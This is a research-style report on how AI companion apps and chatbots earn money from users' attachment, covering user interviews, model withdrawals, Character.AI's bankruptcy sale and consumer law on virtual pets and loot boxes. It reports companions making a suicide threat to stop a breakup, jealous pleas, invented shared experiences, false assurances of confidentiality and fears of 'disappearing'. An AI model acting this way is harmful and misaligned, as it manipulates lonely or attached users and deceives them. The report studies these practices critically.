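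A SuperGrok subscription also included a more capable chatbot, so subscription revenue can't be used to measure how much people were willing to pay for Ani. Similarly, payments from people who talk to ChatGPT for company can't be told apart from payments from people who use it for work.

Revenue figures for companion apps could miss much of what people spend on AI companionship, because some people may pay for other AI apps mainly for that purpose. Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026 Report* (2026) projected that people would spend more than $4 billion in AI apps in the first half of 2026. If, for illustration, 2% of that came from people paying mainly for companionship, it would be $80 million, about as much as all dedicated companion apps took in during the first half of 2025.

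### Enjoyment, obligation and what companies could disclose

Revenue figures for companion apps do not show why subscribers pay. They can include money from people who are fond of a character, people who feel guilty about leaving and people who have tried to leave. In the app store reviews that Rauh and colleagues collected, one Linky user complained that "you can't cancel subscriptions", and a Nomi user reported paying without getting the promised features.

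Companies could separate these groups much better than outsiders can. Their records could show what a character said just before each purchase or renewal, how long the user had been talking to it, and whether the user had recently tried to cancel. If purchases rose after a character said it was lonely but not after an equally long and friendly message, the display of need would be a likely cause.

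Companies could also publish, without identifying anyone, the share of users who pay and the share of revenue from the top 1% and top 10% of customers. Refund requests would help show how often people regret a purchase, although someone who feels guilty about a character may be reluctant to ask for one.

Even with purchase records, researchers would not know why someone paid. To find out, they would have to ask a random sample of customers soon after a purchase whether they had wanted the item, felt sorry for the character or worried about losing it. They could ask the same people a few months later whether they were glad they had paid.

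## What users report, and what happened when companions were changed or withdrawn

In interviews, chat logs and online posts, users explain why they stayed, paid or left, though these sources cannot replace a random survey of paying customers. Companies have also changed or withdrawn companions that people were attached to, and users' reactions show how much of the relationship the company controlled.

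### Sixteen young adults and their companions

Chen and Hiniker spoke with each of their sixteen participants for about an hour. The participants came from seven countries, and ten were still in the relationship. Thirteen also shared excerpts from their chats in response to prompts, such as a bedtime conversation or something memorable they had done with the companion. The excerpts let the researchers read the companions' exact words, though participants chose which ones to share.

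In some cases, the chatbot started the romance. One woman was discussing a topic with a general-purpose chatbot when it wrote an essay about the topic and added thanks to "my human partner". She asked what it had written, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes. Companions also tended to end their messages with a question, which makes it awkward to stop the conversation. When one man told his companion on Grok that its words had made him feel better, it asked him to describe the feeling and offered to "sweet-talk" him for a while.

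Looking after a companion's feelings could take up much of the conversation. The woman whose companion questioned every morning whether she loved him kept swearing that her love was real, but the character would not believe her. In a role-play with him as her professor, he fixated on a male student sitting next to her, and she had to explain herself again.

Another woman's companion on Character.AI expressed suspicion when she mentioned her human boyfriend, so she started calling him her "boy best friend". When she traveled to his city, she got notifications asking why she was with someone else, including one that read "I could be better." She disliked this but was still in the relationship with the companion when she took part in the study.

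A 21-year-old woman had a much worse experience. Another user had created her companion, also on Character.AI, based on a character with a mental illness from a book she did not know well. It insulted her and told her not to wear a dress to a party. When she wanted to break up, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The threat frightened her and seems to have helped drive her away. She told the researchers she was scared to try another AI relationship. The threat may have come from the model imitating a troubled fictional man rather than from a plan to keep customers.

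The experiments on farewells involved people who had known a chatbot for only a few minutes. One woman who had used Replika for weeks or months decided to delete it after an exam because she no longer needed its support. Its farewell made her "second-guess everything" and wonder whether to keep the app, but the relationship still ended. Several years later, she logged back in to look at her old chats for the study, and the character told her it had missed her.

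### Quarrels, paywalls and a fair price

The clearest account linking a companion's moods to payment comes from a 23-year-old woman who used the app BIMOBIMO. When she argued with her AI boyfriend, he would angrily block her, and she had to win him back. The app gave her a limited number of free messages each day. Arguments used them up "really fast", she said, and then she had to pay for more.

A long, happy conversation would have used up the free messages too, but it is easier to put off a pleasant chat until tomorrow than to leave a quarrel unresolved overnight. Her account does not show that the company planned this. An app could earn money this way even if its developers had set the message limit and the character's temper without considering how the two would work together.

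Chen and Hiniker define a relationship-based deceptive pattern as a design that exploits people's impulse to build relationships and leads them to act in the product's interests instead of their own. The quarrels that led to a paywall seem to fit this definition well. The suicide threat fits less well, because it exploited the woman's concern but probably didn't benefit the company.

The definition is hardest to apply to people who think they are getting good value. One 20-year-old man told his companion about relatives who did not understand his autism, and it replied that its own family had seemed to hate its autism. He felt that they could relate to each other. He said the conversations helped his mental health, and "I really do think the $40 is worth it." The companion has no family or autism, so the shared experience was invented, but the comfort he described may still have been real.

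The same man had also decided to leave the companion app Kindroid but could not stick to his decision because the characters' moving faces and hands seemed so lifelike. A customer survey could count him as satisfied or as someone who had tried to quit, depending on the question.

Chen and Hiniker conclude that AI companions "are designed to hold on tightly to their users". Their evidence, like that from the inspections of apps, shows more about how companions behaved than about how they were designed. General-purpose chatbots also ask follow-up questions when people use them for work.

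### Guilt about leaving

Replika users described similar obligations before ChatGPT existed. *Too Human and Not Human Enough* (Laestadius et al., 2024) analyzed Replika users' Reddit posts about mental health from 2017 to 2021. According to *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*, users often felt compelled to attend to their companion's needs and emotions, whether stated by the companion or imagined by the user. Some users may therefore still imagine that a character is lonely even if the company stops it from saying so.

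*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* also reproduces a Reddit post from about 2022 by a Replika user who knew the companion was a program but cared what happened to it. The user had suddenly realized that its existence depended on their conversations, and asked how it could "go on without me" if the user were ever unable to return. The companion had said it would be alone. The user had also read that deleting an account erased the character and their shared history.

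This user's worry was partly right. Whether or not a character can feel lonely, its memories and personality may exist only in an account the company controls, so canceling can feel like destroying something even if the character never pleads. The guilt did not immediately lead to more use. The user had avoided the companion for about a day since the realization, but did not plan to stop talking to it.

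### Relationships with general-purpose chatbots

In the largest of these studies, *Large Language Lovers*, Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026) analyzed 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit community with over 75,000 members, most of whose companions run on ChatGPT. They also surveyed 43 people and interviewed 13. They collected all the data between October and December 2025.

None of the 13 interviewees had set out to start a romance with an AI. Some had first used it for help with job applications or other work, and others for writing stories or role-playing. Five valued having somewhere to talk without being judged, three said the relationship had helped them process trauma, and six felt that AI met emotional needs that the people around them did not. One called theirs the most healing relationship they had ever had with anyone. Several had human partners, and one man's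 wife liked how happy the companion made him.

Some companions expressed fear as well as affection. Three interviewees described companions that expressed worry about "disappearing". Other interviewees said their companion asked them to keep written records of the relationship, and some companions wrote such records themselves. Lee and colleagues found that these displays of vulnerability often strengthened the bond.

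This fits De Freitas's prediction that pleas work better on attached users than on people who have only just met a chatbot, like those in the experiment with Jessie. But people who found a companion's fears off-putting would probably have left rather than joined a forum about loving it, so the interviews are not enough to establish whether the prediction is right.

### What these accounts can show

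Both research teams recruited mainly through online communities, and Chen and Hiniker also contacted people who had posted publicly about their relationships. People found this way are probably more committed than the average user, or have more dramatic stories. Those who tried a companion for a week and got bored are unlikely to volunteer, as are those ashamed of how much they spent.

The communities also influenced the questions in Lee and colleagues' survey. Moderators reviewed them, and the team dropped those about how human the companion seemed from the versions for two Reddit forums, because of concerns that they implied AI was conscious. Recruiting online also brought in spam and answers the researchers considered unreliable. After removing these, they kept only 43 of the 502 responses.

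Accounts like these can show that something happens and how it feels to the person involved, especially when a chat log supports them, but not how often it happens. One of sixteen participants received a suicide threat, but this does not mean that 6% of users do. Similarly, the number of satisfied people on a forum does not show that most customers are satisfied.

Users' accounts are useful for revealing mechanisms that other methods would miss. An inspector who used BIMOBIMO for ten minutes might have noted the daily message limit without learning how it felt to reach that limit during an argument.

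### Closures and sudden changes

Users learn how much they depend on a company when it changes or closes a product. Unlike a Tamagotchi, which can run on a new battery, an online pet lasts only as long as the company keeps its servers running. When Electronic Arts shut down *Pet Society*, a virtual pet game on Facebook, in June 2013, players lost their pets and the clothes and furniture they had given them, some bought with real money.

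In February 2023, the company behind Replika removed erotic role-play, which many subscribers considered part of what they were paying for. The characters kept their names and faces but rejected advances they had previously accepted, and many users felt their partner had become cold. The next month, after protests, the company restored the feature for people who had joined before February. Lee and colleagues cite earlier research showing that such changes to Replika and another app, Soulmate AI, could cause significant emotional harm.

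OpenAI caused a similar upheaval on August 7, 2025, when it released GPT-5 and replaced GPT-4o with little warning. Some of the people Lee and colleagues interviewed felt GPT-4o had been especially good for relationships because of its humor and spontaneity, which they missed in GPT-5. Others described their companions after the change as "censored" or "lobotomized".

Within days, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. People who had talked to it for free now had to subscribe to use it again, so their attachment became a reason to pay, whether or not OpenAI intended this. No public figures show how many people subscribed for this reason. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

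These events differ from a character's plea to stay. Electronic Arts did not close *Pet Society* to make players feel guilty, and a company may have good reasons to change a model. OpenAI had described GPT-4o's persona as "overly flattering or agreeable". Some people in Lee and colleagues' study preferred GPT-5, including one who found that their companion was "no longer mindlessly sycophantic". But if many users love a model partly because it flatters them, some will feel as if they have lost a partner when the company corrects the flattery, and the company will lose money if they leave.

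User complaints helped persuade both Replika's maker and OpenAI to partly reverse their changes, but each company decided who would get the old companion back. Replika's maker based this on when users had joined, and OpenAI on whether they paid.

### Reactions to GPT-5 and attempts to move

About a third of the discussions Lee and colleagues analyzed were about model changes or ways to cope with them. In their daily measurements, the community's language had been growing slightly more positive before GPT-5's release. It changed little immediately after the release, then gradually grew slightly more negative.

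The sampling makes this trend hard to interpret. The researchers collected the forum's highest-rated posts and its newest ones, then added others by the same users. Posts from late 2025 therefore probably include more everyday complaints than older posts, which could make the community's mood seem to worsen. Other changes that autumn, such as new safety restrictions, could also have affected the mood. The interviews are better evidence that GPT-5 itself upset people, since nine of the 13 interviewees said model changes had significantly affected their relationships.

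Users generally saw a model change as something the company had done to their companion, not something the companion had chosen. In the survey, they rated the company's influence on the relationship about as highly as the companion's own, although a sample of 43 could easily miss a modest difference. This view may protect a company from some of the consequences of an unpopular change, because a customer who is furious with OpenAI may keep subscribing to avoid abandoning the companion.

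Some users responded by "porting" their companion, which means recreating it on another company's chatbot. They saved descriptions of its personality and records of important conversations in services such as Google Docs, then gave these to the new chatbot. Some came to think of the companion as a set of traits that did not belong to any one platform.

A companion made largely of text is easier to replace than the Furbies in Turkle's study, because users can copy its instructions and history to another model. The copy may still behave differently. Users found Claude kind but less spontaneous than their companion had been on GPT-4o, and some disliked Grok's "frat-boy" manner. Moving a companion also takes work, and some people are reluctant to direct its behavior because they want it to develop its own identity.

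People who keep such records have more bargaining power, because they can take much of the relationship elsewhere if a company raises its price or changes the model. Users who have not saved anything may lose their companion's memories if they leave, so a company can raise its price further before they do.

### The sale of Character.AI

The company behind Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. According to the court notice reproduced in *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), it wanted to sell or license all or nearly all of its assets, including the app, its AI models and users' conversations. A buyer could therefore acquire people's relationships with their characters.

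Smalley (2026), in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*, reports that Character.AI had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent about two hours a day on the app. These figures come from a court filing by the US Trustee Program, the part of the Justice Department that oversees bankruptcies.

All this use did not make the company profitable. Harrison Dupré (2026) notes in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* that it had settled several lawsuits over harm to teenagers earlier in the year. She adds in a later Futurism article on the auction that, besides these legal costs, the company spent more on running the platform than it brought in. At Ark Invest's estimate of $0.03 an hour from subscriptions, someone who used a companion app for two hours a day would bring in only $1.80 a month. Every reply also costs money to generate,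 so a company can lose money on people who keep talking to a character but never pay.

### Promises of confidentiality

Many users had told the characters things they would not have wanted a stranger to read, often with the characters' encouragement. According to the US Trustee's filing, the chatbot told people who asked about privacy that it was "a safe, confidential space" and would share nothing without their permission. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) quotes a character that posed as a therapist and assured testers from two consumer groups that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me".

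The company had updated its privacy policy on July 1, while looking for a buyer. The policy allowed the transfer of personal information if the company was sold, but it also included the statement "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The US Trustee called the policy ambiguous and asked the court to appoint a privacy ombudsman, an independent expert to advise it on the sale. Oregon's attorney general and other states supported the request. The court agreed, and *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) identifies the ombudsman as Lucy Thompson, a data privacy specialist.

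A character's promise of confidentiality relies on the same bond as a simulated need, though it isn't one itself. People confide in someone they trust, and the company keeps a record of what they say, which it may be able to sell if it runs out of money.

### The states' objection

The first publicly named bidder for the app was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which offered $10 million. Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, reports that the deal depended on a court order allowing users' chats to move to the buyer without asking users again. The bidder had existed for one day when Character.AI selected its offer to open the auction, and Character.AI tried to keep the bidder's backer secret. The judge allowed the bid on the condition that the company name its backer, which was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

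On November 23, the attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia jointly challenged the plan. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the plan covered the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million registered to minors. The chats were linked to information such as IP addresses, which can indicate a user's location, and to risk scores for users the company had flagged.

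The attorneys general objected that, under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have to follow Character.AI's privacy policies or honor requests to delete data, and could pass the data on to someone else. They also argued that the chatbot service itself appeared to violate state laws against unfair and deceptive practices. They asked the court to reject the terms and to require that any sale exclude children's chats and other sensitive data.

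### The December auction

The company announced the result in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Smirks and Pangs won the app, brand and AI models with a bid worth more than $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million, partly for a permanent license to some of the company's intellectual property.

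The winning bid was about $2.70 per monthly user, less than a fifth of the price of a $15 monthly subscription. Lawsuits, running costs and the rushed sale probably lowered the bid, so it is a poor measure of what users' attachment was worth. But it suggests that millions of hours of conversation are not valuable to a buyer unless enough users will pay or watch advertisements.

Character.AI denied that the deal was a sale of data to a data buyer. It said user information would move with the platform so that people could keep their accounts, characters and chat histories. It also said that no accounts or data of under-18s would go to the buyer. That meets one of the states' demands, at least for users the company knows are minors. If a child gave a false age at sign-up, the company might treat the account as an adult's and transfer it.

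People attached to a character benefit from continuity. Deleting their chats would protect their secrets but could also erase what the character appears to know about them. They may want the new owner to have their data so that the relationship survives, even if they would never have chosen that owner. Their attachment makes it harder for them to refuse the transfer.

This argument does not apply to people who have stopped using the app, since they would gain little from continuity. The states counted more than 21 million accounts in the United States, while the app had 12 million monthly users worldwide, so millions of the American accounts were probably inactive. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Smalley that customers should at least have to opt in before a buyer receives their data. Under that rule, people who wanted to keep a character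 could agree to the transfer, and the chats of those who had forgotten about the app would not be sold.

The sale still needed the court's approval in early December. The judge had scheduled a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expected to complete the deal around the end of the month.

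## How regulators have dealt with virtual pets and gacha games

When the states challenged the sale of Character.AI, they relied partly on general laws against unfair and deceptive business practices. For more than a decade, regulators have applied similar laws to games, including those in which a character needs something that costs money.

### The legal tests

Most of these cases depend on one of four tests.

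| Practice | Where the test applies | What makes the practice unlawful |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading or deceptive practice | US, EU, UK | The company says something false, or hides something important, in a way likely to affect customers' decisions |
| Aggressive practice | EU, UK | Harassment, coercion or undue influence significantly limits customers' freedom to choose, and is likely to lead them to a decision they would not otherwise make |
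| Direct exhortation to children | EU, UK | An advertisement tells children to buy something, or to persuade an adult to buy it for them |
| Unfair practice | US | The practice causes or is likely to cause substantial harm that customers cannot reasonably avoid, and the benefits do not outweigh it |

Direct exhortation is the easiest to prove. The Office of Fair Trading's *Children's Online Games Principles annexe* notes that EU law treats it as unfair "in all circumstances". An authority therefore doesn't need to show that any child bought anything. To prove an aggressive practice, the authority has to consider the likely effect on an average customer, or on an average member of a vulnerable group such as young children.

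### The hungry seagull

In April 2013 the Office of Fair Trading (OFT), then Britain's consumer regulator, began investigating whether games pressured children to spend money. It looked at 38 web and app games, according to DMA's *OFT warns games companies to stop pressuring children into in-app purchases*. Monckton Chambers' *Children's online games* (2014) dates the resulting principles to January 30, 2014. The principles explained what the OFT thought existing law required, and did not create new law.

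The sixth of the eight principles in the Office of Fair Trading's *The OFT's Principles for online and app-based games* warns against practices that exploit a child's inexperience or credulity, or put undue pressure on a child to buy something. The document illustrates this with an imaginary game about looking after a seagull. In the version that probably breaks the law, the game tells a child who has run out of ice cream to feed the hungry seagull some "or he will be unhappy". The child can keep the bird happy only by buying more.

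In the acceptable version, the seagull is also hungry, but he will eat either sardines, which the child can easily earn by playing, or ice cream, which is scarce and on sale for real money. The OFT therefore objected to a game that made payment the only way to relieve the pet's distress, but not to a pet that gets hungry or a shop that sells pet food.

By this standard, *Strawberry Shortcake Bake Shop* would have been in trouble in Britain, because players eventually had to pay to fill orders from the main character's friends. *Todo Math*'s tearful character is a harder case, because nothing bad happened to it if the child ignored the free trial, but its tear still suggested that the child's choice had hurt someone.

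Other principles concern clear prices. A game blurs the difference between playing and spending money if it says "Buy a Dachshund puppy" when the price is in virtual bones and "Buy extra bones" when the price is in pounds. The OFT suggested that the game say "Use 30 bones" for the puppy and state plainly that extra bones cost real money.

The OFT closed soon afterwards. Bird & Bird's *Briefing note on the OFT's Principles for online and app-based games* (2014) explains that the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took over on April 1, 2014, and expected games aimed at British customers to comply with the principles from then on.

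### Moshi Monsters and Bin Weevils

The CMA referred two children's websites to the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA), the British advertising industry's self-regulatory body. On Moshi Monsters, run by Mind Candy, children looked after a virtual creature and decorated its home. Much of the site was free, but some missions and areas were only for paying members. On Bin Weevils, run by 55 Pixels, a child who tried to get a pet saw the message "ADOPT THE PERFECT BIN PET! JOIN NOW".

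The ASA upheld both complaints on August 26, 2015, mainly because of the wording. It considered "JOIN NOW" a command to buy a membership, and thought the tiny "X" for closing the message made this worse. It accepted "ABOUT MEMBERSHIPS", which appeared on other Moshi Monsters messages, because that wording only invited children to find out more.

55 Pixels argued that 90% of its players never paid, that its messages appeared only when a child tried to do something restricted, and that purchases took place on a separate page. These arguments did not persuade the ASA, which objected even to "DOSH Top Up", a link for buying the site's currency, because the company could have explained how to buy Dosh without telling children to do it.

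In its Moshi Monsters ruling, the ASA also considered an appeal from characters, "The Super Moshis need YOU". It thought that this appeal and the promise that members would be "super popular" put pressure on young players to subscribe. But it treated both phrases as part of its case about direct exhortation and did not analyze them separately. It told Mind Candy to remove "JOIN NOW" and other direct exhortations to buy. A company could follow that instruction and still have a monster tell a child how much it needs them.

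Mind Candy had promised changes, but the commands were still on its site two months later. On October 27 the ASA put the company on its public list of non-compliant advertisers, according to GamesIndustry.biz's *Mind Candy branded non-compliant by ASA for "direct exhortations to children"*. Two days later, Nutt (2015) reported in Game Developer that the company had changed the site. The ASA cannot fine anyone, and the company seems to have made the changes because of the bad publicity rather than the ruling itself.

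### Star Stable and the price of virtual money

The most recent European case about a game full of animals concerns *Star Stable Online*, in which players ride and look after horses, but little of the case is about the horses. According to BEUC's *Consumer authorities take welcomed first steps against suspected unfair practices* (2025), a Swedish consumer group complained about the game in March 2024. On March 21, 2025, the EU's network of national consumer authorities announced joint action against the game's Swedish maker, Star Stable Entertainment.

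*National consumer authorities and Commission take action on harmful practices*, from Norway's consumer authority, Forbrukertilsynet, gives the Consumer Protection Cooperation Network's main findings on Star Stable Entertainment's game. The game's advertisements urged children to buy things or persuade adults to buy them, and its time-limited offers put undue pressure on children. The company did not explain the game's virtual currency clearly enough for children or make sure that influencers disclosed their advertising. It had one month to respond and propose remedies. Digital Policy Alert's technology policy database entry, *European Commission and Consumer Protection Cooperation Network investigation into Star Stable Entertainment* (2025), lists the case as "under deliberation" and records no outcome.

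On the same day, the CPC Network published seven principles for in-game currencies. According to its *Key principles on in-game virtual currencies* (2025), European consumer law covers purchases made with these currencies just as it covers purchases in euros. Linklaters' *Game changer* explains that the main practical demand is for games to show the price of every purchase in real money. Game companies should also respect customers' right to withdraw from a purchase, and under the seventh principle, designers should take account of vulnerable players, for instance through parental controls.

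These principles are the authorities' reading of the law, and a court could disagree. Industry associations accused the network of "new legal theories and misguided interpretations of EU consumer law", in a statement quoted in GamesMarket's *Case of Star Stable Online*. The European Commission (2025) held a workshop on the principles that June.

### Complete gacha in Japan

Japan stopped one kind of random draw in 2012. In "complete gacha", players who collected every item in a set through paid draws received a rare extra prize. The last item made this expensive. With six equally common items, the first draw always gives the player something new, but once they have five, only one draw in six gives them the item they lack. The expected number of draws for the set is

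6/6 + 6/5 + 6/4 + 6/3 + 6/2 + 6/1 = 14.7

and the last item accounts for six of them. If some items are rarer than others, the set costs more.

In May 2012 Japan's Consumer Affairs Agency announced that complete gacha broke an old rule against "card matching", which bars sellers from offering a prize for collecting a particular combination of cards or tokens. The rule is part of Japan's law on premiums, the extras that companies offer to attract customers. Within days of the first news reports, the large mobile game companies said they would drop the practice, and the agency's revised standards took effect on July 1.

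The decision did not apply to ordinary gacha. The agency reasoned that the character a player gets from an ordinary draw is what they paid for, while the prize for completing a set is an extra. The industry therefore had to give up set-completion prizes but could keep the rest of its business model, including selling chances to get a favorite character.

### Belgium's ban

Belgium went further by treating paid random draws as gambling. Its law defines a game of chance by a stake, an element of chance, and a win or loss, and the win does not have to be money. In April 2018 the Belgian Gaming Commission concluded that loot boxes in *Overwatch*, *FIFA 18* and *Counter-Strike: Global Offensive* met this definition. None of the companies had a gambling license, so they risked criminal prosecution. In Belgium, Blizzard removed paid loot boxes from *Overwatch*, and Electronic Arts later stopped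 selling the currency that *FIFA* players used to buy random packs.

Many other companies kept selling loot boxes in Belgium despite the ban. *Breaking Ban* (2023), by the legal scholar Leon Xiao, found that 82 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there still made money from random draws. An earlier count in Britain, which had no such ban, found loot boxes in 77 of the top 100. The ban seems to have worked on a few famous companies that expected the regulator to notice them, but it did little to protect people who played the most lucrative mobile games. It may also have shifted those players to companies willing to ignore the law.

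### Duties to disclose odds

China has required games to publish the odds of their loot boxes since 2017. *Gaming the system* (Xiao, Henderson and colleagues, 2021) found loot boxes in 91 of the 100 highest-grossing iPhone games there. The researchers could not find the odds for four of the 91 games (4.4%). Only five (5.5%) showed the odds automatically on the page where players paid. In the other games that disclosed odds, players had to look for them, sometimes on a website outside the game.

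In Britain, Apple's app store rules, not the law, required games to disclose their loot box odds, and *What are the odds?* (Xiao, Henderson and Newall, 2023) found that only 64% of the games with loot boxes did so. A legal duty probably makes companies more likely to publish something, though the two countries also differ in other ways. These counts don't show whether players spend less after odds are disclosed, and someone who wants a particular character may know the odds and pay anyway.

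### The Genshin Impact settlement

On January 17, 2025, the US Justice Department filed a case over *Genshin Impact*, a fantasy game in which players assemble a team of heroes, after a referral from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The game had earned more than $4 billion by then. In *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Rebecca Kelly Slaughter*, Slaughter (2025) called the case the first US law-enforcement action on loot boxes.

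According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2025), each draw in HoYoverse's game cost $2 to $3 and had a 0.3% chance of producing the promoted hero. The game guaranteed a top-rated hero within 90 draws, but half the time it was not the promoted one, so a player could need 180 draws, costing $360 to $540. The advertisements promised a "huge drop-rate boost", which the complaint says meant only that the hero was available at all. HoYoverse also paid an influencer more than $100,000 for two videos. One showed her winning a hero after twelve draws in a row, although the game allows at most ten.

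Players had to change dollars into Genesis Crystals, crystals into Primogems, and Primogems into the tokens they used for draws. A draw cost 160 crystals, but crystals were sold in bundles of other sizes. Someone who bought 300 crystals for $4.99 could pay for one draw but was 20 crystals short of a second.

The complaint alleges that voice acting and story give the heroes personalities that players can relate to, which leads some players to pursue particular heroes. It also alleges that HoYoverse encouraged players to show "support or affinity" for characters by paying for draws. This formed part of the claim that selling loot boxes to children and teenagers was unfair in itself.

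All five FTC commissioners voted to refer the case, but two, Andrew Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak, rejected the three counts about the cost of prizes, the currency system and the sale of loot boxes to minors. Ferguson (2025), in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, agreed that the company had misled players about the odds. But he thought working out the price of a draw was no harder than comparing jars of peanut butter, and that parents could avoid large bills by not letting their children use their credit cards. He also wrote that no FTC precedent makes marketing illegal because it is "too enticing". Ferguson became the agency's chairman a few days later.

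HoYoverse settled without admitting or denying the allegations. Besides a $20 million penalty, about 0.5% of what the game had earned, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Stipulation for Entry of Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment* (2025) sets these main terms:

- Players under 16 need a parent's consent to spend real money in the game.
- Players must be able to buy a draw directly with real money.
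- The game must show the odds next to a featured prize, along with the range of what it could cost in total.

The FTC said the company would also have to delete personal information it had collected from children under 13 unless their parents let it keep the data.

American players saw the results that May. Icy Veins' *Genshin Impact is Now Required by Law to Verify the Age* (2025) reports that the game now priced draws in dollars, at $2.59 for one or $21.99 for ten, and estimated that a featured hero would cost between $1.98 and $475.12. Players can see the worst case from such a wide range, but not what they should expect to pay. Showing the share of players who get the hero for $50, $100 or $200 would be more useful.

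Players also had to enter their age or lose access to their accounts, but a 14-year-old could presumably enter a false age. Players outside the United States did not get the new price display. The order also covers the company's other games in the American market, but Icy Veins found no similar changes in them at the time.

None of the terms concerns the heroes' personalities or the company's appeals to players' affection. HoYoverse can still make players love a character and then sell them a small chance of getting her, as long as it is honest about the odds and the price.

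### New national rules

Brazil has since adopted a simpler rule for children. In September 2025 it passed a law, which took effect in March 2026, banning loot boxes in games aimed at minors or likely to attract them, so regulators don't have to decide whether a particular draw is deceptive or counts as gambling. The law's success will depend on enforcement, as in Belgium, and on whether companies keep children out or just raise their games' age ratings.

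South Korea made disclosure of odds compulsory in 2024 and strengthened players' right to compensation for false odds in August 2025. In April 2025, Britain replaced the consumer law on which the OFT had based its principles. The new law keeps the bans on aggressive practices and on direct exhortations to children, and lets the CMA fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover without going to court first. The OFT's hungry seagull example is still only guidance, but a company that ignores it now risks a larger penalty.

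### Applying the tests to a talking companion

Rules about hidden prices are the easiest to apply to companion apps. All five apps that Rauh and colleagues tested sold in-app currency, and the European authorities' reasoning applies whether customers spend it on a virtual horse or on a jacket for a virtual boyfriend. Gambling law is relevant only to the few apps with random draws, such as Linky. Price rules do not stop an app from having its character beg, as long as the app states every price clearly.

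The ban on direct exhortation would cover a companion that told a child to buy it a present, if a regulator treated the message as advertising, as the ASA did with messages inside games. It would not protect adults, and it would miss many pleas to children, because "I get so lonely when you run out of messages" is not a command to buy anything and "Please don't leave" is a request for time rather than money. Compliance would also be harder to check than it was for the fixed text the ASA could read on a game's screen, because a companion might write a different message to every user.

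The rules on aggressive practices fit simulated needs better because they cover pressure as well as commands, and they protect adults. The woman on BIMOBIMO who had to pay to finish an argument with her AI boyfriend was in much the same position as the child with no ice cream. The rules may also apply without a purchase, since European Commission guidance from 2021 counts continuing to use a service as a decision that the law protects.

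A regulator would find it harder to show that a plea significantly limits an average adult's freedom to choose. The plea in De Freitas's experiment delayed people only briefly, and most companies would say that anyone can close an app. The case would be stronger if the regulator could judge the plea by its effect on people who are lonely or already attached to the character. Britain's new law may help, since it covers vulnerability caused by people's circumstances as well as by their age or health.

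Deception law works well for factual promises, such as a character's assurance that a chat is confidential. It is less suited to "I'll miss you", which many users don't take literally but respond to anyway. The alternative is the American unfairness test, which does not require a false statement. Under Ferguson's reading, a company could answer that users can avoid the harm by canceling. He did not rule out a case about addictive products aimed at children and teenagers, but only with strong evidence on each part of the test.

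## How regulators and legislators have dealt with AI companions

Since 2023, most official action against the makers of AI companions has concerned privacy, suicide and sexual content. How these companies profit from attachment has come up mainly in regulators' questions and campaigners' complaints. Some legislators have gone further. A Washington State law that takes effect in January 2027 restricts purchases presented as necessary to a relationship, but only when the user is a minor.

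### The FTC's questions about money

In September 2025 the FTC ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies (which runs Character.AI), Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to answer questions about their companion chatbots. The FTC presented the inquiry mainly as a way to protect children, but it also asked how the companies "monetize user engagement". The orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law, because the FTC issued them under a power that lets it study an industry without a specific law-enforcement purpose.

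The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave each company 45 days to describe every way it earned or planned to earn money from a companion, including subscriptions, advertisements, in-app purchases and the sale of user data. Each company also had to report monthly revenue and profit, with revenue broken down by source and by users' age, and hand over any research it had done on the link between revenue and how much people used the product.

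The FTC also asked about features that made chats longer or more frequent, whether or not they were designed to do so. A company's answer therefore had to include a clingy character even if nobody had planned the clinginess. The FTC requested the instructions behind the 25 most popular characters in each age group, and the reasons companies had rejected any safety measures they considered.

The companies' answers to the FTC could fill some gaps in outside research. A character's instructions might show whether a company told it to plead, but monthly revenue totals would not show what the character said just before a purchase. The public may learn little about any one company, because the FTC reports confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymous form. None of the five apps that Rauh and colleagues inspected belongs to a company on the FTC's list.

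### Complaints, fines and lawsuits

In January 2025, advocacy groups including the Young People's Alliance asked the FTC to investigate Replika. They alleged that its maker, Luka, advertised it deceptively and designed it to make users emotionally dependent. The complaint dealt with attachment more directly than most government actions have, but it contains only allegations.

Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million in 2025. It found that Luka lacked a proper legal basis for using people's data, had not adequately explained its practices, and had no effective way to keep children out. The authority did not rule on whether Replika exploited its users' affection. Rauh and colleagues found similar privacy problems in other companion apps. The terms of Linky and Nomi, for example, allowed the companies to use personal data for "any purpose".

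State lawsuits have focused on safety. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026, alleging that it endangered children. Florida sued OpenAI that June, and eight more states followed in October. The eight states allege that OpenAI presented ChatGPT as safe when it was not, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has strong protections for young users. Also in October, the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards and privacy.

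| Action | Stage | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| FTC orders to seven companies, 2025 | Questions for a study | Children's safety and how companies earn money from engagement |
| Complaint to the FTC about Replika, 2025 | Allegations by advocacy groups | Deceptive marketing and emotional dependence |
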